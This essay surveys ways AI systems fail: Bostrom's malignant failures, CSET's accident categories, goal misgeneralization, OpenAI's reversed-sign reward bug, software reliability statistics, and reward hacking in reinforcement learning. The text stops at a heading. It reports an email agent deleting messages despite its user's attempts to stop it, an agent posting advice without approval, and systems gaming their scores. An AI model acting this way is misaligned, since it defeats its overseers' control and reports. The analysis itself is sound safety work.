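In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways a project to build a superintelligent machine could fail. In many cases the machine doesn't do much and its builders can try again. Bostrom calls these failures benign, and he calls a failure malignant if it leaves no second chance.

Accounts differ on how bad a malignant failure has to be. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a set of notes for a reading group on the book, defines it as one that involves human extinction. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* requires an existential catastrophe. This category is wider because it also includes the permanent destruction of part of humanity's potential, so people could survive a malignant failure under this definition.

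A malignant failure also requires a great deal of success beforehand, because only an extraordinarily competent machine could do so much damage. But most failures of machines whose abilities work are benign in Bostrom's sense, including sweeping dirt under a rug. His distinction therefore splits the failures of nearly working systems into two groups, and it classes most wrong objectives as benign, along with every crash.

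This makes the historical record less reassuring than it looks. Humanity is still here and able to try again, so every AI failure so far has been benign, but that would be true whether the danger ahead was large or small.

Bostrom describes three forms of malignant failure. One is perverse instantiation, which John Danaher, who discussed the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates with the goal of making people smile. A superintelligent machine with this goal might paralyse everyone's face in a beaming smile. If its programmers had forbidden it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

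In infrastructure profusion, a machine turns most of the available resources into equipment for reaching its goal. Bostrom argues that even a limited goal could lead to this. Suppose a machine has to make at least a million paperclips and has apparently done so. There is still a tiny probability that it miscounted, which a sensible reasoner would never set to exactly zero. If the machine has no other goal, it always gains a little by making more paperclips or building a larger computer to check the count.

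The obvious fix is to let the machine stop once it is 95 percent sure. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it would reach 95 percent in a way people would consider natural. Danaher admits he doesn't know what to make of this reply. There are so many outlandish possibilities that it is hard to say which ones an argument about superintelligence has to take seriously.

Bostrom's remaining form, mind crime, is the mistreatment of conscious beings that the machine simulates. A member of the reading group pointed out that it doesn't seem to fit the definition, because it needn't stop humans from carrying on as before and could easily happen twice.

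Failures are easy to sort by their consequences after the event, but beforehand someone has to predict whether a badly designed AI will simply not work or will take over the world. Grace suggests basing the prediction on the level at which the error occurs. If a driver types the wrong address into a satellite navigation device, the device will guide the car efficiently to the wrong place. If someone miswires the device, it will probably not work at all. The cleaning robot's score is like the address, and the program that adjusts its parameters is like the wiring.

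### What went wrong in operation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) for policymakers concerned with systems that exist or soon will. The report divides failures into three kinds, none of which depends on superintelligence. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system tries to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it is running.

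Two of their invented scenarios involve the same electricity company, whose software starts and stops power stations according to expected profit. In one scenario, an engineer elsewhere accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity into a public feed. The software shuts down several large plants within seconds and blacks out the region. This is a failure of robustness, since the software was doing its proper job with false information.

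The company then adds a filter for obviously wrong data. In the other scenario, a long heat wave drives up prices, and the new version earns large profits by constantly changing the plants' output. Its objective doesn't account for wear, and in the fifth week dozens of turbines break and the lights go out again. The filter could not have prevented this second blackout, because the data was accurate and the objective was incomplete. Customers would have noticed little difference between the two blackouts.

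Investigators can apply this division to a real accident by checking whether the inputs resembled the training data, whether the stated objective matched what the operator wanted, and whether anyone could have seen the trouble and stopped it. An accident may involve several of these faults. If the company's engineers had been unable to override the software during the heat wave, the accident would also have involved a failure of assurance.

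The scheme largely leaves out prototype failures because it concerns systems that people already rely on. Arnold and Toner hope that developers will find most cases of reward hacking in testing, but they expect even the rarest malfunctions to occur once systems are used widely enough and in varied enough conditions. It is also somewhat unclear how they would classify a system that learned the wrong goal from a correct score and reveals it only in unfamiliar surroundings. This could be a failure of robustness, because the surroundings are unfamiliar, or of specification, because the goal is wrong.

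### Abilities and goals

Suppose the company replaces the camera with a human inspector whose scores measure exactly how well the robot has cleaned. It trains the robot at night, in empty offices where everything loose on the floor is rubbish. Then it sends the robot to an office with glass partitions, where people work late and keep their handbags on the floor. One version of the robot doesn't recognize glass and pushes against a partition until its battery runs out. Another finds its way around the partitions and puts the handbags in the bin.

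The inspector might give either robot 10 points out of 100, down from 90 in training. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) argues that a single score like this hides an important difference. He proposes two axes, one for how well a system's abilities survive a change of situation and one for how well its goal does. The robot at the partition has lost its abilities, while the robot with the handbags still has them but no longer uses them for what the company wants.

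Mikulik considers losing the goal more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable system might hinder attempts to shut it down. So more robustness isn't always better. If the robot learned to handle glass partitions, for example, it would put more handbags in the bin. He suggests we might prefer that some systems become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

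He was thinking mainly of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that searches for ways to achieve an objective that may differ from the one its developers used in training. He relates his two kinds of failure to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls benign and malign failures. Bostrom uses similar words for different categories. Binning a handbag would be malign in Christiano's sense but benign in Bostrom's, because the owner can get it back.

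The concept of goal misgeneralization grew out of this division. A system misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers at first called these failures of "objective robustness", and have since produced them in experiments. In the empty offices, a robot that removes rubbish and a robot that removes everything loose behave the same way and get the same marks. Training on those marks therefore does not favor either one, even though the inspector never makes a mistake.

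Specification gaming results from a faulty scoring rule, whereas goal misgeneralization can happen even when the rule is correct. A better rule would have helped the robot that hid dirt under the rug. The robot that threw away handbags already had a correct rule, but there were no handbags in the office where it was trained.

Mikulik concedes that his two axes have no obvious measure, whereas a fall in performance is easy to calculate. A reader of *2-D Robustness* proposed a way to measure ability separately. Researchers would infer which reward the system seems to be pursuing from its behaviour in the new situation, then train a fresh system to do equally well on that reward and count the training steps. If the fresh system needed many steps, the original must have been highly capable.

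The proposal gives sensible results for the robots. A new robot would learn to push against glass almost at once, but it would need long training to collect handbags all over an office. But the proposal would underrate a capable system that had a good reason to do something simple. For example, a robot that stood still because someone was asleep on the floor would get almost no credit for ability.

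Other readers disputed whether behaviour can reveal ability and goal separately. One gave a picture of a panda that fools an image classifier as an example of a plain failure of ability. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. The same problem arises with the handbags. A robot that bins them may be unable to tell them from rubbish bags, or it may be able to tell them apart but have the wrong goal.

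The theoretical difficulty is that if we assume a clumsy planner is a perfect one, we will attribute to it whatever strange goal its clumsiness happens to serve. A researcher in the discussion accepted this but thought that giving up the distinction would go too far. Some robots plan by searching through possible movements, and in a new setting the search may become too hard. It is natural to call that a failure of ability, even though an observer could invent a goal that the bad movements achieve. We also usually have more evidence than one episode of behaviour. If a different instruction or a little extra training makes a system behave correctly, it probably had the ability already.

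The table applies the four divisions to three of the robots.

| Division | Test | Spins in place | Hides dirt under the rug | Bins handbags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or philosophical (Yudkowsky) | Would the result have been good if the system had worked as its builders meant? | Technical | Technical | Technical |
| Benign or malignant (Bostrom) | Can people try again? | Benign | Benign | Benign |
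| Robustness, specification or assurance (Arnold and Toner) | Were the inputs strange, the objective wrong or the controls too weak? | Hardly applies before release | Specification | Robustness or specification |
| Abilities and goals (Mikulik) | Which of them survived the new situation? | Neither had developed | No failure, judged by the score | Abilities only |

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's divisions do not separate these robots. Mikulik's separates them best, but it does not count hiding dirt under the rug as a failure, because he measures success against the objective used in training, and a robot that hides dirt from the camera does well on that objective.

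### A reversed sign at OpenAI

An error like the misplaced minus sign that made the cleaning robot spread dirt also occurred in the training of a real language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they adjusted a version of GPT-2 to suit human tastes. In one task, the model had to continue a text in a positive, happy tone. People chose the best of several continuations, a second network learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to raise the predicted rating.

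A model trained only to raise that rating may drift into odd text that the second network happens to like. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty, so that the full reward was

R = r − β × D

Here r is the predicted rating, D measures how much the text differs from what the original model would have written, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty probably changed sign twice. Reversing the whole reward gives −r + β × D, which favours both bad ratings and straying from normal English. Reversing the penalty again gives −r − β × D, which favours badly rated text that still reads like normal English.

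The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. The model soon learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They suggested that the raters could have halted the training if they had had something like the cord that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota assembly line.

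In Yudkowsky's terms this was a technical failure, since the team wanted something reasonable and the code didn't do what they thought. In Bostrom's terms it was benign, because they could correct the sign and train the model again. But it had one of the two features of a malignant failure, since much of the system had to work before it could write fluent pornography on any subject.

The case fits the CSET division less neatly. It was a failure of specification in that the model was optimized for something its designers didn't intend, but they had specified the right objective and the code had corrupted it. It was also a failure of assurance, because nobody was awake to stop the run. Robustness wasn't the problem, since no strange input was involved.

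On Mikulik's axes, the model's abilities were intact but its goal was wrong. The training objective was wrong from the start. The model learned exactly what the training rewarded, and the failure didn't need a new situation to reveal it, so this was not goal misgeneralization.

The cause was an ordinary coding error, which programmers would expect to produce a crash or gibberish. If the bug had reversed the whole reward once and done nothing more to the penalty, the result would probably have been gibberish, which is a prototype failure. Almost the same error could therefore have produced either kind of failure. Grace's rule about levels still works here if we apply it to where an error takes effect, because this mistake was in the code but changed the goal the system pursued.

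### Crude failures and careless people

Ihor Kendiukhov argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) that a moderately capable machine with crude and recognizably bad goals could cause a catastrophe if people respond badly enough. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He says most stories of an AI takeover give the machine extraordinary powers because they assume that people will defend themselves reasonably well. His view differs from Bostrom's, whose requirement that much must go right first suggests that a catastrophe would take a brilliant machine.

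The reversed sign at OpenAI is first on his list of reasons to expect a bad response. He also describes how a director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her real email account. The agent began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. In another incident at Meta, an internal agent posted advice without approval, an employee acted on it, and staff could temporarily see data they had no permission to view.

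Kendiukhov extrapolates from such cases to larger ones. A government might order a laboratory to switch off its safety filters because the filters hurt competitiveness, or a company might leave out a safety technique that adds 2 percent to its costs. In his most extreme example, AIs slightly better than human scientists work with human sympathizers on a deadly virus. The work is slow and partly public, and some people object, but the people with power are busy or unconvinced.

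The incidents are good evidence of carelessness, but weaker evidence that people would fail to stop a disaster in progress, since the director did reach her computer and the team at OpenAI did find the bug. One reader of the essay argued that without an AI that rapidly improves itself, a disaster large enough to kill everyone is much less likely. A smaller one might halt AI development by wrecking the chip factories and research laboratories it needs.

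A small change in people's behaviour could matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain failure of a nearly working system leads to catastrophe once in a thousand times if people respond well and once in ten times if they respond badly. With a 1 percent chance of a bad response, the overall risk is about 0.2 percent. If that chance rises to 50 percent, the same machine carries a risk of about 5 percent. P(F | W), the probability of serious harm from a system that nearly works, therefore depends on how people respond as well as on the system.

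Kendiukhov's argument undermines the idea that whether a program can do its task is a good guide to how much harm it will cause. A program that crashes is harmless on a test bench, but if its owners have already put it in charge of a power station, a crash may be enough to cause a blackout. There is still a difference between programs that can do their tasks and programs that can't. The AIs in his extreme example are capable scientists, and the email agent could find and delete messages.

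## When does one failure carry information about another?

A program that crashes and a later one that works often have the same developers, much of the same code and the same scoring method. Whether the crash is evidence about the later program depends on what the two share and on what the developers did in between. A few small calculations with invented numbers show how. Only the results credited to named researchers describe real software.

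### Nine thousand more designs that do nothing

Suppose a company can choose among 1,000 candidate designs for its cleaning robot. Of these, 940 do nothing useful, 50 work but pursue a wrong objective, and 10 work as intended. A design picked at random has a 5 percent chance of working but pursuing a wrong objective. But if the company keeps picking at random until it finds a design that works, the chance that this design pursues a wrong objective is 50 in 60, or 83 percent.

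If we add 9,000 designs that do nothing, the chance that a random pick is capable and wrong falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The company's search becomes about ten times as long, but it still ends with one of the same 60 designs, and the chance that this design is wrong is still 83 percent. Once we know that a design is capable, the number of designs that do nothing doesn't affect the chance that it is wrong.

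The result depends on an assumption that the example hides by giving the numbers in advance. A real developer has no such list and has to estimate the proportions from experience. Let θ be the fraction of all designs that work, and φ the fraction of working designs with a wrong objective. If a developer tries designs at random and finds k that do nothing, m that are capable and wrong, and n that work as intended, the probability of that record is proportional to

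(1 − θ)^k × θ^(m + n) × φ^m × (1 − φ)^n

The number of dead designs, k, appears only in the factor with θ. So if the developer's initial beliefs about θ and φ were independent, dead designs are evidence about how rare working designs are, but not about how many of the working ones are wrong. The beliefs aren't independent for someone who suspects that a hard problem makes both working designs and good objectives rare. For that person, each dead design is weak evidence that more of the working ones are wrong.

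When the condition does hold, the developer's estimate of φ after 10,000 dead designs and no working ones is exactly what it was before the first attempt, because m and n are both still zero. A sceptic who began by thinking that working designs are mostly safe can go on thinking so, but neither the sceptic nor a pessimist can cite the 10,000 failures as evidence.

### A careless team

The reply in the 2011 thread said that code so full of bugs would hardly turn out friendly. This assumes that the bugs and the unfriendliness share a cause. Suppose, for example, that a team is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful team's prototype crashes half the time, and 20 percent of its working systems have a wrong objective. A careless team's prototype crashes 95 percent of the time, and 80 percent of its working systems have a wrong objective. Either team keeps trying until a system works.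 Before the first test, the chance that the final system will have a wrong objective is 50 percent, halfway between 20 and 80.

Then the first prototype crashes. Among 100 careful and 100 careless teams, we would expect 50 careful ones and 95 careless ones to have this experience. The chance that the final system will have a wrong objective is now

(95 × 80% + 50 × 20%) / 145 ≈ 59%

After three independent crashes, there is about an 87 percent chance that the team is careless and about a 72 percent chance of a wrong objective, so early failure is now evidence of danger. More crashes can't raise the chance of a wrong objective above 80 percent, because that is the chance for a team we are certain is careless.

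These forecasts apply before any attempt has worked. A success would also be evidence that the team is careful, since a careful team's next attempt is ten times as likely to work as a careless team's.

| Crashes so far | Chance of a wrong objective, before the next attempt | The same chance, if the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 59% | 30% |
| 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10 | 80% | 79% |

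In this example, a working system is therefore somewhat reassuring, but earlier crashes still raise the chance that its objective is wrong. That chance is 25 percent if the robot works on the first attempt and 44 percent if it works only after three crashes.

If an inspector learns that the engineers are careless, the chance of a wrong objective is 80 percent whether they have had no crashes or twenty. The crashes are evidence about the objective only when the inspector doesn't know whether the engineers are careless.

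The calculation also assumes that crashes are more common among careless teams. In a field so new that every team's prototypes crash 95 percent of the time, a crash doesn't help to tell the two kinds of team apart, and the estimate stays at 50 percent. If the sceptics are right that almost any program crashes on its first run, that is a reason to ignore a first crash. Three crashes count as three pieces of evidence only if they have separate causes. If a single loose wire stopped the robot three times, the last two stops add no evidence, and the estimate stays at 59 percent.

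### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Failures can share a cause even when nobody was careless. Engineers who build safety-critical software have sometimes asked several teams to write the same program separately and let the finished versions vote, hoping that the other versions would outvote one that made a mistake. The scheme works well if the versions fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption, by Knight and Leveson, used 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a version failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, but that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

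Different versions of a program may fail on the same input because their programmers made similar errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give another explanation, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the input is more likely to be a hard one, and other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

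Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 200. Two versions fail together on one input in 400, a hundred times as often as the one in 40,000 expected if their failures were independent. Someone who has just seen version A fail should raise their estimate of the chance that version B fails on the same input from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

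A failure at one company may be strong evidence about a competitor's product. If two companies both judge their cleaning robots by photographs of the floor, and one finds that its robot has been hiding dirt under rugs, the other has good reason to check for the same problem. News that the first company's robot spun in place because of a loose wire would be much weaker evidence about the second company's robot.

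Such dependence can stay hidden for a very long time. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours, so two independent ones would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails about a thousand times as often as the engineers think, but a 100-year test would probably not produce a single joint failure.

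### What a crash can teach

Crashes can also make the final system safer. Suppose that after each crash the team reviews the whole design, including the score, and that each review cuts the chance of a wrong objective by a fifth. One crash still suggests carelessness and raises that chance to 59 percent, but the review lowers it to 47 percent. After three crashes and three reviews, it is 37 percent. Each further crash, followed by a review, lowers the chance that the finished system will have a wrong objective.

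With smaller lessons, whether the chance of a crash rises or falls depends on how many crashes there have been. If each review cuts the chance by only a tenth, it rises from 50 percent to 53 percent after one crash and 54 percent after two, drops just below 50 percent after four, and reaches 28 percent after ten. As we become sure that the team is careless, we learn less about it from each crash, but the lessons from the reviews keep adding up.

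This assumes that careless teams learn as much as careful ones, which overstates how much careless teams learn. If only careful teams learn, and each of their reviews cuts the chance of a wrong objective by a fifth, the overall chance is still 58 percent after one crash and rises to 71 percent after three, because the teams with the most crashes are mostly careless ones.

The lesson from a failure also has to apply to the system's objective. If an engineer can fix a crash by tightening a loose wire, the crash gives nobody a reason to check what the score rewards.

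Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that early faults can be a good sign. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports that, in two releases of a major system, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules, the separate parts of the program, that later had almost no faults in use. If carelessness alone explained the faults, modules with many faults in testing would also have had many after release. Testers may have examined those modules more thoroughly and repaired what they found, or customers may seldom have used them. A count of early faults depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many faults there were. The pattern comes from a single system, and faulty parts of other systems may well stay faulty.

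### What testing leaves behind

Repairs change which faults a program contains, and this weakens the link between its past and future failures even if nobody learns anything general from them. Suppose a robot starts with 110 faults. Ten are frequent, each causing a failure once every 10 hours on average, and a hundred are rare, each causing one every 10,000 hours. Engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. At the start, the robot fails about once an hour, and the frequent faults cause 99 percent of the failures.

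If a fault strikes at random at a constant rate r, the probability that it has not yet struck after t hours is exp(−r × t). As long as it remains, it adds r to the robot's failure rate. The expected failure rate after t hours of testing is therefore

Σ r × exp(−r × t)

where the sum runs over all the original faults. After 100 hours, a frequent fault has only about one chance in 22,000 of having escaped, so the engineers have almost certainly removed all ten. A rare fault has a 99 percent chance of having escaped. The engineers will have found about one of the hundred, and about 99 remain.

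The robot now fails about once in 100 hours instead of once an hour. The next 100 hours of testing will turn up about one more fault and lower the failure rate by less than 2 percent. To halve the rate, the engineers would have to test for nearly 7,000 hours.

This example illustrates selection by debugging. By the end of the first 100 hours, the engineers have logged and fixed about eleven faults, ten of them frequent and one rare. Even if all eleven were harmless, that would be weak evidence about the 99 that remain, because those are all rare and only one of the eleven was. The remaining faults aren't necessarily worse, though. Testing removes faults according to how often they occur, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours may only make a light flicker.

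The formula holds only if the engineers notice every strike. If they notice only a fraction d, a fault survives t hours of testing with probability exp(−r × d × t). Suppose the robot hides dirt under a rug once every ten hours, and an engineer looks there one time in a thousand. After 100 hours, this fault has a 99 percent chance of surviving, the same as one of the rare faults, but it strikes a thousand times as often. If nobody ever looks under the rug, d is zero and no amount of testing will remove the fault. A wrong objective can survive testing in this way even though it affects the robot's work every day.

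### A third of the faults in IBM's software

Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM's software is a real counterpart to the robot with 110 faults. According to Cobb and Mills's *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (1990), Adams examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills sort his data by the average time before a given fault would cause a failure for a single user.

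| Average wait for one user | Share of fixes | Share of the failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The rarest two groups account for 61.6 percent of the fixes but 2.9 percent of the failures. The most frequent two account for 1.4 percent of the fixes and 53.7 percent of the failures. The nine products were very similar, with between 31 and 35 percent of the fixes in each belonging to the rarest group.

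IBM could learn about a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years because so many customers ran the same code. If 5,000 copies of a program run continuously, such a fault will occur somewhere about once a year. Adams concluded that customers gained most from having a few frequent faults removed early in a product's life. After that, a typical customer did better to wait for a problem than to install every fix in advance.

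The data fit the idea that debugging leaves mostly rare faults, and they probably understate the proportion that are rare, since they can't include faults too rare for any customer to have encountered. But they come from failures that users recognized and reported, so a program that competently did the wrong thing without anyone noticing would not appear in them.

Real repairs are also less tidy than the robot's. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced most failures to an earlier attempt to fix some other failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite his work as evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. An early failure can therefore lead to a later one, because the repair it prompts may introduce a new fault.

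### How long would a test have to be?

Once the engineers have removed the frequent faults, they may hope to show that the robot is safe by running it for a long time without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much such a run can prove. They assume that failures arrive at some constant but unknown rate, and that the observer begins with no idea what the rate is. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least t more is

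t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we have no other information, a robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and about a 9 percent chance of working for another 10,000. A commonly quoted requirement for critical equipment in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even a 50 percent chance of a billion hours without failure, we would first have to watch the equipment run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

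Someone who already has strong reasons to trust a program can claim higher reliability after a shorter test, but almost all of the confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. That person must more or less believe the claim before testing starts.

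They also found diminishing returns like those in the robot's failure rate. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, a little less than a fourfold improvement, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it only just meets that requirement, engineers testing one copy would wait on average 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

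Steep early improvement doesn't bring extreme reliability within reach of testing, even on the optimistic assumption that the trend never flattens. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment on six programs. As testers removed bugs from one of them, its probability of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent in six stages. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were gone, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

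Few AI systems have to be as reliable as an aircraft's controls, and testing can establish more modest levels of reliability. A popular system also accumulates operating hours quickly, since a million copies running for 1,000 hours each add up to a billion hours. But most of those hours come after release, when failures affect customers, and they don't help with a wrong objective that nobody can see.

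### Arguing from earlier products

Developers can instead appeal to their record with other systems. For a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of success next time, starting from ignorance, as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes in ten attempts, the estimated chance that the next product will succeed is 11/12, or about 92 percent. That would be good enough for most purposes, but it leaves an 8 percent chance that the product will fall short.

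Even this figure holds only if the next product is the same kind of thing as the last ten. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They ask how similar, if at all, a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to one that interprets the pilot's controls in flight. It is no easier to say how similar a weak AI is to a strong one. The same doubt applies to arguments from failure, because anyone who generalizes from a hundred crashed prototypes to a working system has to give a reason for treating that system as the same kind of thing.

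In other kinds of engineering, people often have such a reason. They debug a prototype extensively, change as little as possible in the next version, and test each new part under more stress than it will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini think these habits help with software too, but usually less. A bridge that carries a heavy lorry will also carry a lighter one, but a program may fail on one particular combination of events and handle all similar ones correctly.

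In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written about 20 years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that the original's basic message still held. Some requirements had become even stricter. The designers of the protection system for a nuclear reactor proposed in Britain had to show that it would fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor two decades before.

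By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The two authors replied that longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether one can trust the software running the test and whatever decides if each result is correct. The cleaning robot's camera has the same weakness.

The 2011 article also rejects a common reading of the original, that testing can never support claims beyond some fixed number such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can gather about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

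According to a further argument from 2011, good development practice and mathematical proof are evidence that a program has no faults at all, which is different from evidence that it fails less than once in a given number of hours. This distinction is particularly relevant to objectives because a wrong objective is also either present or absent. Someone who reads the scoring rule and asks how a clever robot could raise its score may learn more about whether the objective is wrong in an afternoon than from another thousand hours of tests.

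### When each side is right

Early crashes are irrelevant to the danger from a working system if their causes, such as a loose wire, have nothing to do with the system's objective. They are also irrelevant if we already know about whatever the crashes and the objective have in common, for example because an inspector has told us that the team is careless. They are relevant if they are our best clue to something that also affects the objective, such as the quality of the team or the difficulty of the problem. In that case, the crashes make the working system look more dangerous, unless the team has learned from them.

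The sceptics have a stronger case about projects that may never produce a working system. Suppose the company with 1,000 designs can make only ten attempts. It has about a 38 percent chance of ending up with a capable robot that has a wrong objective. With the extra 9,000 dead designs, the chance is only 5 percent. The extra dead designs therefore make a large difference if the company will give up after ten attempts, but almost none if it will never give up or if another company will continue where it stopped.

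Sceptics can also be right about systems that do work, if developers apply what they learn from crashes to the objective, or if a wrong objective tends to stop a system from working. Loosemore's argument about confused machines amounts to the second claim. Suppose that of 110 designs, 100 have a wrong objective and 10 have the right one. If 99 of the wrong designs and 5 of the right ones crash, six designs work, and only one of those has a wrong objective. Knowing that a design works therefore lowers the chance that its objective is wrong from 91 percent to 17 percent.

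An engineer couldn't distinguish this company from the one at the beginning, whose working designs were mostly wrong, by counting crashes, because both would report a long series of failures. The engineer would have to examine some of the crashed designs to find out whether a bad objective contributed to the crashes.

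## What happens to failures as a learning system improves?

Alex Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, retells a colleague's story about training an agent to find its way around a room. Each attempt ended if the agent walked out of bounds, but leaving carried no penalty. Inside the room, the agent lost points easily and hardly ever gained any, so it learned to leave at once and finish with a score of zero. This was the highest-scoring behaviour it could find, so the fault was in the scoring, though someone who saw only the result would probably say that the agent had learned nothing.

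Irpan heard the story secondhand, but it describes a prototype that failed because its objective was wrong, which is what an engineer would look for among the crashed designs. But inspecting one failed agent doesn't show how failures change as agents become more capable. To see that, researchers have to compare systems of different ability on the same task.

### Ten runs of the same program

Irpan wrote about deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner is a large neural network. A number called the random seed determines chance choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters, so two runs with the same code, score and settings but different seeds can end differently.

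In one of Irpan's tests, a program had to balance a pendulum upright, which is about as easy as such tasks get. Its score rose as the pendulum came closer to vertical. After fixing the bugs in his code, he ran the program with ten random seeds. Three of the runs failed, and he remarked that a 30 percent failure rate "counts as working". In another team's experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to learn to run, about a quarter of the runs earned almost no reward.

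Irpan had needed six weeks to get this far, instead of the two or three he expected. When a run did no better than chance, he couldn't tell whether the code had a bug, the settings were poor or the random seed was unlucky.

Henderson and colleagues studied this sensitivity systematically in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). Results varied with the seed, the simulated environment and the implementation of an algorithm. Even multiplying every reward by a constant, which doesn't change which behaviour is best, could make a significant difference. The team's most surprising result, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), came from running one algorithm ten times with identical settings. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves seemed to come from two different algorithms. Every paper the team had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

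Five runs are too few to estimate a program's failure rate reliably. If a program fails in 30 percent of runs, five runs have a 17 percent chance of including no failures and a 16 percent chance of including three or more. Two laboratories could run the same program five times each, and one could report that it always works while the other reports that it usually fails.

Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had dealt with most of the problems Irpan raised. Even with those methods, results still depend on the random seed. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training simulated robots, reports five runs of a hovering task with one seed and five with different seeds. The learning curves coincided when the seed was the same and spread out substantially when it varied. The spread doesn't show how often training fails, since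 a robot may learn to hover slowly or quickly, but Bista still warns that a single lucky seed is not evidence that a method works.

Irpan's pendulum experiment is an example of early failures that are unrelated to the objective. The three failed runs differed from the seven successful ones only in their random seeds. All ten runs used the same score, so if it had been faulty, nobody could have discovered this by counting the failures.

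### A robot on its back

The HalfCheetah robot is scored on its forward speed. In one run that Irpan describes, it ended up pushing itself along on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward scored better than standing still, and then that a hard push after the fall produced a flip and a little more speed. Once it was flipping every time, wriggling along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. In another task, a jointed arm had to reach a target. Its random starting parameters produced very strong forces, so it spun rapidly and never explored long enough to learn anything else.

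Both robots were stuck in local optima, although the scores rewarded what the designers wanted. Irpan thought such cases were much more common than reward hacking. This was an experienced researcher's impression of 2018 systems, and he didn't count cases.

The exceptions in his essay required surprisingly little ability. A robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and it got more reward the higher the red block's bottom face was. It learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. In another project, researchers trained a program to summarize news articles and rewarded it for a high score on ROUGE, which automatically compares a summary with one written by a person. The program got the highest ROUGE score of the models they tested, but its summaries were fragmented, so the researchers chose a different model.

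Neither program could do its job properly, but both had found ways to score well. A system can therefore exploit a faulty score early in its development, as soon as it can perform a trick that the score rewards. Tipping a block is easier than stacking it, so that fault appeared early. If a trick is harder than the intended solution, the developers will see only genuine attempts at the task until the system is capable enough to perform the trick.

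### When a stronger agent does worse

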